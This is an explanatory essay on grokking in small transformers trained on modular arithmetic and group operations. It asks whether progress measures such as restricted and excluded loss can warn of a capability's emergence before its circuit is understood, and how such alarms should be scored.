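# Progress measures for grokking: can they be built before the circuit is understood?

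## Grokking, progress measures and the circularity problem

Grokking occurs when a neural network fits its training data early, does badly on unseen examples for a long time, and then rather abruptly begins to answer them correctly. The usual demonstration uses modular arithmetic. Addition modulo 113 is ordinary addition except that the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small one-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training sum correctly, but it did poorly on the test sums until it had been through the training set around 10,000 times. Its accuracy on them then climbed to nearly 100%.

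Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported and named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in the blanks in incomplete tables of a mathematical operation, in which an arbitrary symbol stood for each number, a task they compare to a Sudoku. In their best-known example, division modulo 97, the network reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training entries within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to reach the same level on the missing ones.

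Examples that researchers keep back in this way are *held-out data*. They show whether a network has learned a rule or only a list. Training reduces the *loss*, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The loss is about 4.7 if the network spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers, and close to 0 if it is nearly certain of the right one. Accuracy is coarser, because it counts only how often the correct answer gets the highest probability. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes a network whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example while some wrong answer stays just ahead. Its loss falls from 4.6 to 0.8, but its accuracy stays at zero. Some apparent jumps appear only because accuracy hides gradual improvement of this kind. Grokking is harder to explain this way,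 because the held-out loss also stays high through the long plateau.

A *circuit* is the part of a network that carries out a particular computation. Two circuits matter in grokking: a memorising circuit, which stores the training answers, and a generalising circuit, which computes the answer for any input. Zhao gives a small example in arithmetic modulo 5. Suppose the training set holds three sums: 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table reproduces all three but can't answer 2 + 4, while the rule for addition modulo 5 gives 1. Both fit the training set equally well, so something other than the training score has to determine which one the network uses. In most grokking experiments this is *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks all of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) slightly towards zero at every step. Weights then stay large only where they lower the loss enough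 to make up for the shrinkage, which favours whichever circuit can fit the training set with smaller weights.

Researchers use *ablation* to find out which part of a network a behaviour depends on. They remove a piece of the computation, or replace it with something uninformative, and see what gets worse. Because each training step overwrites the weights, they also save copies during training, called *checkpoints*. Without these, nobody could later examine the network as it was during the plateau.

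People concerned with AI safety took up modular arithmetic because larger systems also acquire some abilities abruptly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that if a little more training can bring on a new capability, testing a half-trained model gives limited assurance about the finished one. Grokking is a laboratory version of that problem that is easy to rerun and has a known right answer, but it is not a model of how language models learn. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) first wrote up the modular-addition work in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, and in a review later added beneath it, Nanda calls grokking a fragile, transitional state. With somewhat more or less data, the network generalises or memorises straight away, and the effect requires many passes over the same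 examples. A warning method that works on grokking has therefore passed only the easiest test available, while one that fails there is unlikely to work anywhere else.

### What a progress measure is

The idea that something inside the network changes steadily while its loss and error stay flat comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022). Their task was sparse parity, in which the input is a string of bits and the label depends on whether the number of 1s at a few particular positions is odd or even. The network has to discover which positions count. This is hard because a guess that has all the positions right but one predicts the label no better than a coin toss. Error stays flat for a long time and then drops sharply. Barak and colleagues argue that training strengthens the right positions a little at a time, without this showing in the loss or error,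 rather than searching blindly until it gets lucky. If so, there should be *progress measures*, which they describe as single numbers, computed from the state of training (the weights at a given step), that predict how long the network will take to succeed.

Nanda and colleagues adopted the term but changed its requirements. In their account, a hidden progress measure must precede the abrupt change, be causally linked to it, and vary more smoothly than the behaviour does. The causal link is the most important requirement, because without it a count of training steps would qualify. That count precedes every transition and rises smoothly, but it rises in exactly the same way in a network that will never generalise. Researchers usually establish the link by ablation. If the measure tracks a computation that the behaviour depends on, removing that computation should destroy the behaviour.

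Barak and colleagues' definition requires a progress measure to predict when a transition will happen, but Nanda and colleagues' definition does not. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures can't make this prediction, because they have no general notion of a critical level at which the transition occurs. A quantity can therefore satisfy their three conditions, and explain a transition very well, without showing someone watching the training run whether the jump is 500 steps away or 50,000. Later usage mostly follows this looser definition. Barez and colleagues, for instance, define a progress measure as a quantity that varies continuously as a mechanism forms and can therefore track it before the behaviour changes. Whether such a quantity can also forecast the transition has to be tested experimentally.

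### The circularity problem

Nanda and colleagues started with the fully trained network and worked out that it adds by combining waves of a few frequencies, its *key frequencies*. They used these to define restricted loss (the loss when only the output components at those frequencies remain) and excluded loss (the training loss when those components are removed). They then computed both at earlier checkpoints. Nanda said in a 2023 interview with AXRP that he tried hard to understand the network at the end of training, and "what happened during training just fell out."

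For someone who wants a warning, that order is a problem:

1. To warn from a network's internals that capability X is on its way, one needs a measure that tracks the circuit for X.
2. Researchers define such a measure from the finished circuit.
3. The finished circuit exists only in a network that already has X.
4. The measure therefore becomes available only once X has arrived, which is too late for a warning.

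"Circularity problem" is a descriptive label for this argument. The papers state the point as a limitation and do not use the name. Nanda and colleagues write that their metrics are specific to small networks on a single task, and that larger models seem to require measures that do not depend on the task. Barez and colleagues make the more general point that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then evaluate it retrospectively. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) makes the related point that the measures for sparse parity, modular addition and a later family of group theory tasks each exploit the algebra of their own task. Nanda is bluntest in his review, where he says that his techniques are very specific to modular addition and not much use on real models.

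The argument is valid, but each of its premises has a gap, and most research on the question in effect tries to exploit one of these gaps.

The premise that a warning must track the specific circuit for X is false if some signal behaves the same way before every transition, whatever the task. Such a *task-agnostic measure* could be built without knowing the circuit, but it would probably be less informative because it would not show which capability is about to emerge.

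Researchers have usually derived the measure from the finished circuit, but they might do otherwise. Zhao remarks that a mechanistic measure is possible in modular addition because the correct wave structure is known in advance from the mathematics of the task. This seems to conflict with Nanda's account of extracting the structure from a trained network, but they can both be right. The mathematics gives the family of waves that a compact solution can use, but not the handful of frequencies that a particular network will settle on, which are needed to compute restricted loss.

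The premise that a circuit exists only once the capability does may not hold for all its parts, because some part may have to form before the rest can work. Such a *precursor* would be visible early, but knowing that it belongs to the circuit for X normally requires studying a network in which the whole circuit already works. That could be a different network, perhaps a smaller or older one.

So the argument doesn't prove that early warning is impossible. In practice, it is a reason to ask where the information about the circuit in any proposed measure came from. That information can come from the mathematics of the task, another network, a part of the circuit that forms early, or a signal common to all tasks, but not from the end of the same training run.

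### Explanation, monitoring and first warning

How much the circularity matters depends on what the measure is for.

The circularity does not matter for *explaining a past transition*, because the final network and the saved checkpoints are available to study. Nanda and colleagues used their measures mainly for this purpose, and criticisms of restricted loss as an alarm do not reduce its value as an explanation.

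*Monitoring a new run of a task already understood* is an intermediate case. Someone has already studied the circuit in an earlier network, so premise 3 is no longer an obstacle, but the new network may not build the same circuit. In modular addition, networks that differ only in their random initialization can end up with different key frequencies. The method for computing restricted loss still applies to the new run, but the key frequencies from the earlier network may not. If the measure requires the new run's final frequencies, the circularity returns, because those aren't known until training ends. A usable monitor has to find the key frequencies during training or work without them.

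The third use is *warning of a capability's first appearance*, and the circularity argument applies fully here. If no network has the capability yet, there is no circuit to take apart. Unfortunately, this is also the case that matters most for safety, because the new capability might be hazardous.

Nanda and colleagues sketch three ways their approach might extend to large models, which differ in how well they suit this last use. In the most hopeful scenario, researchers come to understand large models thoroughly and use parts of the mechanisms they find as progress measures. This would still not cover a capability's first appearance, since the mechanism has to be present in some model before anyone can find it. In the middle scenario, which they consider relatively plausible, researchers understand only fragments of large models and use small, fully understood ones as a guide. This helps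 when the small model also has the capability, or at least a recognisable component of it. In the last scenario, nobody finds understandable mechanisms in large models, so researchers rely on the output of automated analysis that no human can read, or on task-independent measures developed on many small networks. Although this scenario is the most pessimistic, it contains the proposal best suited to a capability never seen before.

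The distinction between monitoring and first warning is not sharp in practice, because a skill may be new to large language models but familiar from a toy network. How far knowledge of the toy network then counts is partly a matter of judgement.

### Alarms and how to score them

A progress measure is a curve, and using it as a warning requires a rule for deciding when the curve has moved far enough. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) uses a common type of rule, which raises an alarm when the quantity exceeds a set multiple of its baseline in the same run for a set number of consecutive measurements.

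Scoring such a rule requires an exact definition of the event it is meant to predict. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, defines the event as the moment when behaviour first crosses an absolute criterion. This rules out criteria such as "half of this run's best score", which would reintroduce hindsight because the best score is known only after the run ends. The level chosen also matters. Zhao points out that raising it from 95% to 99% accuracy can change the reported length of the grokking delay.

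*Lead time* is the number of training steps from the alarm to the event. In Howe's scheme, an alarm that comes after the event scores zero, and an event with no alarm is a miss.

Lead time means little by itself. A rule that sounds the alarm at the first step of every run never misses and has the longest possible lead time, but its *false-alarm rate* is 100%. This rate is the share of alarms among runs in which the capability never arrives. Wang and colleagues insist on reading the two figures together, since a lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. Conversely, a rule that reacts only as the jump is happening can rank a set of runs perfectly, from earliest to latest, without giving advance warning of any of them. Howe therefore reports ranking skill and lead time as a pair.

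So a study in which every network eventually generalises cannot yield a false-alarm rate, however many networks it includes. It needs *negative controls*, which are runs in which the capability cannot or does not arrive. Some of these runs merely stopped too soon and would have succeeded with more training, so an alarm in one of them may be correct. Others have settled into the wrong internal structure. The cleanest controls are runs that a researcher has built so that the capability cannot form. Howe asks for at least five negative runs in every portion of the data. This is a lenient requirement, because a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 45% would raise no alarm in any of the five about one time in twenty.

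Finally, evidence is *retrospective* when researchers chose the measure after they knew the outcome, and *prospective* when they fixed it beforehand. Retrospective evidence has two weaknesses. Researchers can plot hundreds of quantities from a training run, and some will rise before the jump by chance. A measure built from the final circuit is also bound to look good at the end of training, so only the timing of its earlier movement is informative. In the strict form of a prospective test, which Howe calls blind validation, researchers fix every constant in advance, train new networks and score them once. Old checkpoints can serve nearly as well if whoever set the rule had not seen how those runs turned out. Retrospective evidence is enough to explain a past transition, but for either kind of warning it is only a reason to run a prospective test. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all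 the evidence so far is retrospective.

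## The original case study: restricted loss for modular addition

Nanda and colleagues' evidence for restricted loss is retrospective, but some of the measure's ingredients depend less on hindsight than others.

### The network

The network reads three symbols (a, b and an equals sign) and returns 113 scores, called *logits*, one for each possible answer. An answer's probability is e raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of these powers over all 113 answers, so only the differences between logits matter. An answer whose logit is 10 higher than every other gets more than 99% of the probability.

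The model processes its input in three stages. An *embedding*, which is a lookup table, replaces each number with a list of 128 values. An attention layer with four heads then gathers information about a and b at the position of the equals sign. Finally, this information goes to a layer of 512 neurons (the *MLP*), each of which passes its input on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, and two matrices convert the neurons' activity into logits. Nanda and colleagues left out layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers. This omission makes the weights easier to read.

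They trained with the AdamW optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Every step used the whole training set, so each epoch, or pass through the data, was a single step. The main run lasted 40,000 epochs. Only 12,769 input pairs exist, so they could measure test loss on all of the roughly 8,900 they held out.

### How the network adds

Modular addition works like a dial with 113 positions. Turning the dial by a and then by b leaves it at a + b, and the return to 0 after 112 comes for free. The network does the same thing with sines and cosines, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. At frequency k, the point goes round the circle k times as the number runs through its 113 values. With w standing for 2πk/113, the computation has four steps:

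1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). This is easier than it sounds, because the table needs only 113 values of each wave.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values together and combine the products according to two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
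3. For each candidate answer c, the output matrices compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants stored in the weights, so this step is only a weighted sum.
4. The network adds up the results for several frequencies. The total is the logit for c.

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which makes c the right answer. One frequency would therefore be enough in principle, but some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For 100 + 20, the right answer is 7. At frequency 14, 7 scores 1 and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. Frequency 35 clearly distinguishes 15 from 7 by giving 15 a score of −0.990, but another wrong answer, 23, scores 0.994 at frequency 14 and 0.961 at frequency 35. At frequency 52, 23 scores well below zero. The main run ended up with five key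 frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, 7 would score 5 in total and 15 about 1.4.

### Evidence that the network works this way

The first clue was in the embedding weights, which have appreciable strength at only six of the 56 distinct frequencies. There are 56 because k and 113 − k give the same wave. Later layers use five. A weighted sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) over those five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variation in the 113 × 113 × 113 logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in a single frequency explains more than 85% of their variation.

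A good fit doesn't prove that the network relies on the thing fitted, so Nanda and colleagues intervened as well. They swapped parts of the computation for what the algorithm predicts, or deleted parts, and measured the loss again:

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) parts of those formulas | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
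| Replace the logits with the weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Delete all but 40 of the 12,769 wave components of the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity that carry the five frequencies | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

The last row provides most of the evidence. Without those ten directions, the network does worse than chance, with a loss above the 4.7 of a uniform guess. The improvements in the middle rows are large in relative terms (up to 80%) but make no practical difference, because the loss is already close to zero. Those rows matter because they show that removing nearly everything outside the proposed algorithm did not make the network perform worse.

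Four more runs, identical except for their random starting weights, had the same pattern of results. Deleting the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and deleting everything else lowered it. The key frequencies differed between runs. They were 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one run and 40, 44 and 53 in another.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the original analysis describes what the neurons output but not how they compute it, which leaves step 2 unexplained. Nanda and Lieberum list smaller unexplained details in the same network, such as a sixth frequency that the embedding represents but the neurons don't use. These gaps matter for a full account of the network, but much less for restricted loss, which depends only on the form of the output.

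### The two measures

To compute restricted loss at a checkpoint, one needs the final network's key frequencies and a way of splitting logits into waves. For any one candidate answer c, the logits for all pairs (a, b) form a grid of 113 by 113 numbers. A *two-dimensional Fourier transform* rewrites such a grid exactly as a sum of 12,769 fixed wave patterns, much as one can break a chord down into notes. The procedure is then:

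1. Run the checkpoint on all 12,769 pairs and transform the logits.
2. Keep the constant pattern and the patterns that make up cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the five key frequencies. There are 20 of the latter, four products of sines and cosines for each frequency.
3. Set all the other patterns to zero, convert back to logits, and compute the loss.

Excluded loss is measured only on the training pairs, with the key frequencies deleted instead of kept. Deleting them should have little effect on the loss if the network has memorized the answers, but should raise it if the network uses those frequencies to compute even the sums it was trained on.

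Both measures assume that the filter separates the two circuits. The generalising circuit is concentrated in a few wave patterns by construction. A memorised answer is a spike at one point of the grid, and its transform spreads evenly over all 12,769 patterns. Filtering for restricted loss would shrink a lone memorised logit of 10 to less than 0.02. Real memorisation covers thousands of pairs at once and could in principle overlap with the key frequencies. In the AXRP interview, Nanda grants that the separation is "not entirely obvious" but expects it to hold in practice. He also calls the procedure slightly weird, since it edits the outputs after the network has run and leaves the computation unchanged. Restricted loss is thus the loss of a hypothetical network that outputs only the checkpoint's waves.

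Nanda and colleagues also tracked the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay acts on directly, and the *Gini coefficient*, a measure borrowed from the study of income inequality. They applied the Gini coefficient to the strengths of the frequencies in the embedding and output weights. It is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a few have nearly all the strength.

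### Three phases

Plotted over the main run, these curves divide training into three phases, after which little changes:

| | Memorisation (to epoch 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | flat and high | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls with training loss | rises | levels off |
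| Restricted loss | high | begins to fall | keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | roughly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | rises | falls smoothly | falls sharply |

The training and test losses showed no visible change for 8,000 epochs, but excluded loss climbed throughout. Because excluded loss involves ablating the key frequencies at every checkpoint, its rise is direct evidence that the network increasingly relied on them to answer the training sums. Restricted loss adds evidence that those frequencies alone were getting better at sums the network had never seen. Most of the generalising circuit was therefore in place before the test loss moved, and the sudden improvement in test performance came while weight decay was removing the memorising circuit.

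The boundaries between phases are less sharp than the table suggests. Restricted loss drops considerably further during cleanup, so Nanda concludes in the interview that the two later phases overlap. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also finds three stages in a simpler two-layer network, but describes them as memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, in which weight decay prunes leftover noise and sharpens the waves. On both accounts, the network makes steady progress during the plateau, which counts against the idea that it moves at random until it happens to find the solution.

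Nanda and colleagues set no threshold for the four quantities, so we cannot measure how much warning each would have given. The curves do show that excluded loss moves earliest and that restricted loss begins to fall before the test loss. The Gini coefficient is attractive because one can compute it without knowing which frequencies the network will end up using, but its sharp rise coincides with the jump. It is also an unreliable sign of generalisation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout (switching off neurons at random during training), six networks learned to add with at least about 99.6% accuracy, yet the Gini coefficients of their embeddings ended between 0.19 and 0.26, compared with mostly 0.55 to 0.8 in networks with weight decay.

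The sum of squared weights needs no knowledge of the task, but its behaviour doesn't carry over well to other tasks. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to tell whether two numbers have the same parity. The overall size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its starting level throughout the plateau. Restricted loss, as they adapted it to this task, also did poorly. It began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss, while the plateau in their example run lasted around 9,000 epochs. The long head start that restricted loss gives in modular addition evidently doesn't occur in every network that groks.

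### A worked example

A network can contain a good adding circuit for thousands of epochs and still get nearly every new sum wrong, because the memorising circuit can produce large, arbitrary logits on pairs outside the training set. Training never penalises the network for its outputs on those pairs.

A simple example is addition modulo 7 with a single frequency, where the generalising circuit gives each answer c the logit α·cos(2π(a+b−c)/7) and α is the strength of the circuit. For 2 + 3, the right answer is 5 and its logit is α. Its neighbours 4 and 6 get 0.62α, and the answers three places away, 1 and 2, get −0.90α. The loss is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the seven logits, minus the correct logit. A network that gave all seven answers equal probability would have a loss of 1.95. At α = 1 the loss is about 1.18, and at α = 5 it is 0.27.

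Now suppose the memorising circuit adds 10 to the logit for the answer 1:

| | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right answer, 5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Logit of the wrong answer, 1 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| Answer the network gives | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |
| Loss of the full network | 8.10 | 1.08 |
| Loss with the memorised logit removed | 1.18 | 0.27 |

Between the two columns, the circuit becomes five times as strong and the bottom row, which stands in for restricted loss, falls by more than three quarters. The answer is wrong in both columns, but removing the memorised logit makes it right in both, even at α = 1, where the circuit is still weak. The example simplifies the real network by holding the memorised part fixed, so the full loss falls along with the restricted loss. In the real run, the test loss stayed high throughout circuit formation.

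The example also shows why restricted loss can't predict when the jump will happen. The answer flips when α passes about 5.26, where restricted loss is 0.25. If the memorised logit were 20, α would have to reach 10.5, where restricted loss is 0.04. At a restricted loss of 0.25, the first network is therefore about to change its answer, while the second is only about halfway to the α it needs. Restricted loss leaves out the memorising circuit, but the timing of the change depends on how strong that circuit still is.

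### What the analyst had to know

Restricted loss for the main run depends on four pieces of knowledge that someone watching training at epoch 5,000 would not necessarily have had.

1. **The Fourier basis.** The analyst had to know that waves are the right units in which to describe the logits. In terms of individual pairs or individual neurons, nothing so simple would have shown up. For a task with as much mathematical structure as modular addition, this is a guess that one could make in advance.

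2. **The form of the algorithm.** Of all the wave patterns available, the measure keeps those that depend on a + b. Nanda says in the AXRP interview that he needed a week and a half of staring at the weights to see this, and another week or two to refine it, and that it was "emphatically not obvious in foresight." He adds that a researcher at DeepMind came up with the same algorithm independently. So it was possible to find it by another route, at least for a person who was already thinking about this problem.

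3. **This network's key frequencies.** Nanda and colleagues read these off the output weights, which requires weights in which the winning frequencies already stand out. They did so at the end of training.

4. **That the run ends in generalisation.** The analyst knew that there was a jump to explain and which finished network to treat as the destination. Even the end point was partly a choice. According to Nanda and Lieberum, the original run went on to epoch 50,000, but they cut it off before a small, unexplained change around epoch 43,000, when the test loss rose slightly.

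Mathematics alone can't supply the key frequencies, but Nanda and colleagues mention a way to avoid identifying them beforehand in a footnote to their 2023 paper. One can compute excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest value, which will reflect whichever frequency the network depends on most. They report that this version looks broadly similar to the original, though they omit the plots. It still requires the wave basis and the form of the algorithm, but both can come from mathematics or from an earlier network. The circularity is therefore probably avoidable when monitoring a new run of modular addition.

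He et al. proved for simplified networks that, within each neuron, the frequency with the largest initial strength and the best-aligned phase grows exponentially faster than the others. It might therefore be possible to tell early which frequencies a network will use, but the result applies only to single neurons. In their own experiments, with 512 neurons and addition modulo 23, the neurons together covered all 11 possible frequencies. So the result doesn't show that one could have picked out the main run's five final frequencies from the 56 possible ones by inspecting its starting weights.

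Knowledge of the outcome is harder to replace. A falling restricted loss is a warning only if it tends not to fall in networks that never generalise, and the original study provides very little evidence on this. Nanda and colleagues trained a network without weight decay, which never grokked, and its excluded loss did not rise, as it should not in a negative control, but they show this for only one random start. They also had runs, trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs, that failed to generalise within 40,000 epochs, but they plot only the ordinary training and test losses for those runs.

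Later work gives some reason to worry about false alarms. The networks in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) have no attention layer but learn the same kind of wave structure for modular addition. When enough of the training labels were wrong, the networks never generalised, but most of the structure still formed. The study extracted the phases of the waves (how far each one is shifted) from networks that scored 0.40% and used them to build idealised models that scored 95.8%. A measure that responds to the structure could well have triggered an alarm in those runs. Whether that alarm would be false depends on its purpose. The networks could not add, so by the usual scoring the capability never arrived, but they contained an algorithm that someone with the right method could extract, and a safety team might very much want to know that.

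### Two stated limits

Nanda and colleagues concede that their measures are specific to small networks on a single task, and that finding them took a lot of manual work. The method transfers more easily than the measures, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) repeats it for other mathematical groups. But researchers must work out which components to keep for each new task, and modular addition makes this unusually easy because all the possible inputs fit in a small table, a single circuit performs the whole computation, and the right basis is a standard one. Even computing restricted loss involves running the network on every possible input, which nobody can do with a language model.

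They also concede that they cannot say in advance when the change will come. Memorisation was complete by about epoch 1,400 in all five of their runs, but circuit formation and cleanup then took different lengths of time, so one can't predict the change by counting forward from the end of memorisation. When his interviewer asked how the work bears on foreseeing rapid changes, Nanda raised the objection that a progress measure isn't much good without a threshold, and he called it correct. He thought such measures would be much more exciting if one could both identify the critical level and extrapolate to it, but even without that he preferred having one to being "totally blindsided."

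He had tried an extrapolation of this kind. He took the network's logits at every checkpoint, reduced them to the two directions in which they varied most over the run, and projected the path forward. As he remembered it, the method predicted from epoch 8,000 that the network would grok at 11,000, and it grokked at 10,500. That would have been a respectable forecast, but he had computed the two directions from the whole run, including the part he was trying to predict. The method stopped working when he used only the checkpoints up to the time of the forecast, and he did not know why.

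## Repeating the analysis on other networks and tasks

Anyone who reverse-engineers a second addition network has a large advantage over Nanda, who needed weeks for the first, because they already know that waves are the right basis and what the algorithm looks like. They still don't know which key frequencies the new network will use, or whether it will generalise at all.

### The key frequencies

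Nanda and colleagues list the key frequencies of 32 networks that learned to add. Five of these networks differ only in their random start. They use 20 frequencies in total, counting repeats, and only three (31, 42 and 52) appear in more than one network. Picking the same number of frequencies at random for each network would also produce about three shared frequencies. Five networks that add modulo 53 use three or four frequencies each, out of 26, and no frequency appears in more than two of them.

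We would expect this from the symmetry of the task. If we multiply every number by 3, modulo 113, all true sums stay true: 20 + 30 = 50 becomes 60 + 90 = 37. But this relabelling turns each frequency into a different one. Since the starting weights and the choice of training sums are random, nothing favours one frequency over another when the modulus is prime. Knowing the frequencies from earlier runs would therefore not help us guess those of the next one, and there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56.

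Not every measure needs them, however. In the main run, where the test loss began its sudden drop around epoch 9,400, the options compare as follows:

| Measure | What the analyst must know | When it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | Basis, form of the algorithm, key frequencies | Begins to fall between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 |
| Excluded loss | Basis, form of the algorithm, key frequencies | Rises from about epoch 1,400 |
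| Largest excluded loss over all 56 frequencies | Basis, form of the algorithm | Much like ordinary excluded loss |
| Gini coefficient (sparsity of the frequencies) | Basis | Rises slowly at first, sharply from epoch 9,400 |
| Sum of squared weights | Nothing about the task | Falls smoothly from about epoch 1,400, sharply from epoch 9,400 |

The third row looks like the best compromise. It does without the key frequencies and apparently keeps most of the lead time, which could be as much as 8,000 epochs. But the largest of 56 noisy numbers will sometimes be high by chance, so the alarm threshold would have to come from runs that never generalise. The sum of squared weights turns just as early, but it reveals nothing about what the network is learning, and it hardly changed in Lin and Wang's parity task.

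*Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes another measure that can be computed without knowing the network's frequencies. It is the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers, such as 7 and 8. This is very easy to compute, but the paper reports that its changes are nearly identical to those of the test loss. It could therefore replace the test loss when there are no held-out data, but it would give little or no advance warning of grokking. Its value also depends on which frequencies the network uses. For waves of equal strength, neighbours are about 36 times as far apart at frequency 52 as at frequency 1, so a threshold set on one network may not suit another.

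*Two Speeds of Learning* goes further by using measures that depend only on how cleanly a network's internal activity separates inputs with different correct answers, not on the algebra of the task. On modular addition, these measures improve gradually before the jump.

### The form of the algorithm

For a large family of related tasks, researchers can now look up in a textbook most of what Nanda had to work out about the form of the algorithm. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks to combine the elements of *groups*. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, one element that changes nothing, and a way to undo every other. The numbers modulo 113 under addition form a *cyclic* group. Another group is S5, the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two elements means carrying out one reordering after the other.

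A *representation* assigns a matrix to every element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices gives the same result as combining the elements. For addition modulo 5, one representation assigns each number k a rotation by 72k degrees. For example, 2 + 4 = 1, and rotating by 144 degrees and then by 288 gives 432 degrees, which is the same as rotating by 72. The matrix for a rotation by an angle θ has cos θ in both diagonal entries and sin θ and −sin θ in the other two. Rotating by 144k degrees instead gives a second representation. Modulo 113 there are 56 such representations, one for each frequency.

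The algorithm that Chughtai and his co-authors propose works for any finite group:

1. The embedding turns a and b into their matrices.
2. The neurons multiply the two matrices, which gives the matrix of the combined element ab.
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights multiply this matrix by the one that undoes c, and add up the diagonal of the result (its *trace*). The trace is the logit for c.

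If c is right, undoing it cancels ab exactly and leaves the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For 2 + 4 modulo 5, the right answer, 1, scores 2, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.62, and the other two score −1.62. These scores are twice the cosines in the original algorithm.

Every representation of a finite group breaks down into a short list of basic ones. S5 has six, apart from a trivial one that assigns 1 to everything. The simplest is the *sign*, which is +1 or −1 depending on whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps. The *standard* representation uses four-by-four matrices whose trace is the number of objects left in place, minus one. With this representation, step 3 amounts to counting how many of the five objects c puts where the right answer puts them, then subtracting one. The right answer scores 4, and no other scores more than 2.

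The main S5 network had only 128 neurons and no attention layer, and it trained on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs. It used the sign and standard representations. Removing the standard representation's part of the product from the neurons raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, while removing the sign representation's part raised it only to 0.0009.

Restricted loss can now be defined for any group. It is the loss after keeping only the directions of neuron activity that carry the matrix of ab for the network's key representations, which in the main run made up 17 of 128 dimensions. Excluded loss is the loss after deleting those directions instead. The three phases reappeared on a longer timescale. Memorisation took about 2,000 epochs, circuit formation lasted until epoch 87,000, and cleanup lasted until epoch 120,000. Excluded loss rose throughout circuit formation, and restricted loss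 had begun to fall by the end of it.

Chughtai and colleagues then repeated the analysis on seven groups, with two kinds of network and four random starts each. They conclude that the algorithm is universal, but that networks differ in which representations they use. Of four transformers trained on S5, two used the sign and standard representations, and two used sign with a different four-dimensional representation. For addition modulo 113, the transformers used three or four frequencies, and the networks without attention used between 10 and 15. So the key representations, like the key frequencies, must be identified separately for each run. This is a much smaller problem in S5, because six representations allow only 63 possible combinations, and a monitor could track them all.

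The general recipe for restricted loss sometimes goes wrong even on a finished network. One transformer added modulo 118 with a test loss of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, but its restricted loss was 1.01. It evidently relied on something that the filter removed, and anyone watching restricted loss would have thought its circuit was only partly built. The opposite happened in a network trained on A5, the group of 60 reorderings of five items that take an even number of swaps. Its restricted loss was practically zero, although its test loss was still 0.195.

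### The basis

A measure can also fail because it tests for the right kind of structure in the wrong basis. The clearest case is *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024), which trained small transformers on subtraction, multiplication and various polynomials modulo 97 and tracked two quantities. *Fourier frequency density* is the share of wave components that are at least half as strong as the strongest one, so it is low when a few frequencies dominate. The *Fourier coefficient ratio* compares the cosine and sine parts at each frequency, and is low when one part is much larger than the other.

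When the task is addition, the density falls as the network groks and the ratio stays high, whereas in multiplication the ratio falls and the density stays at 1.0 throughout. An analyst who had learned from addition that a generalising network concentrates on a few frequencies would watch the density and miss the transition in multiplication. The density is also flat when the task is a² + ab + b², which the network failed to learn from the same share of training data, so the analyst couldn't use it to tell the success from the failure.

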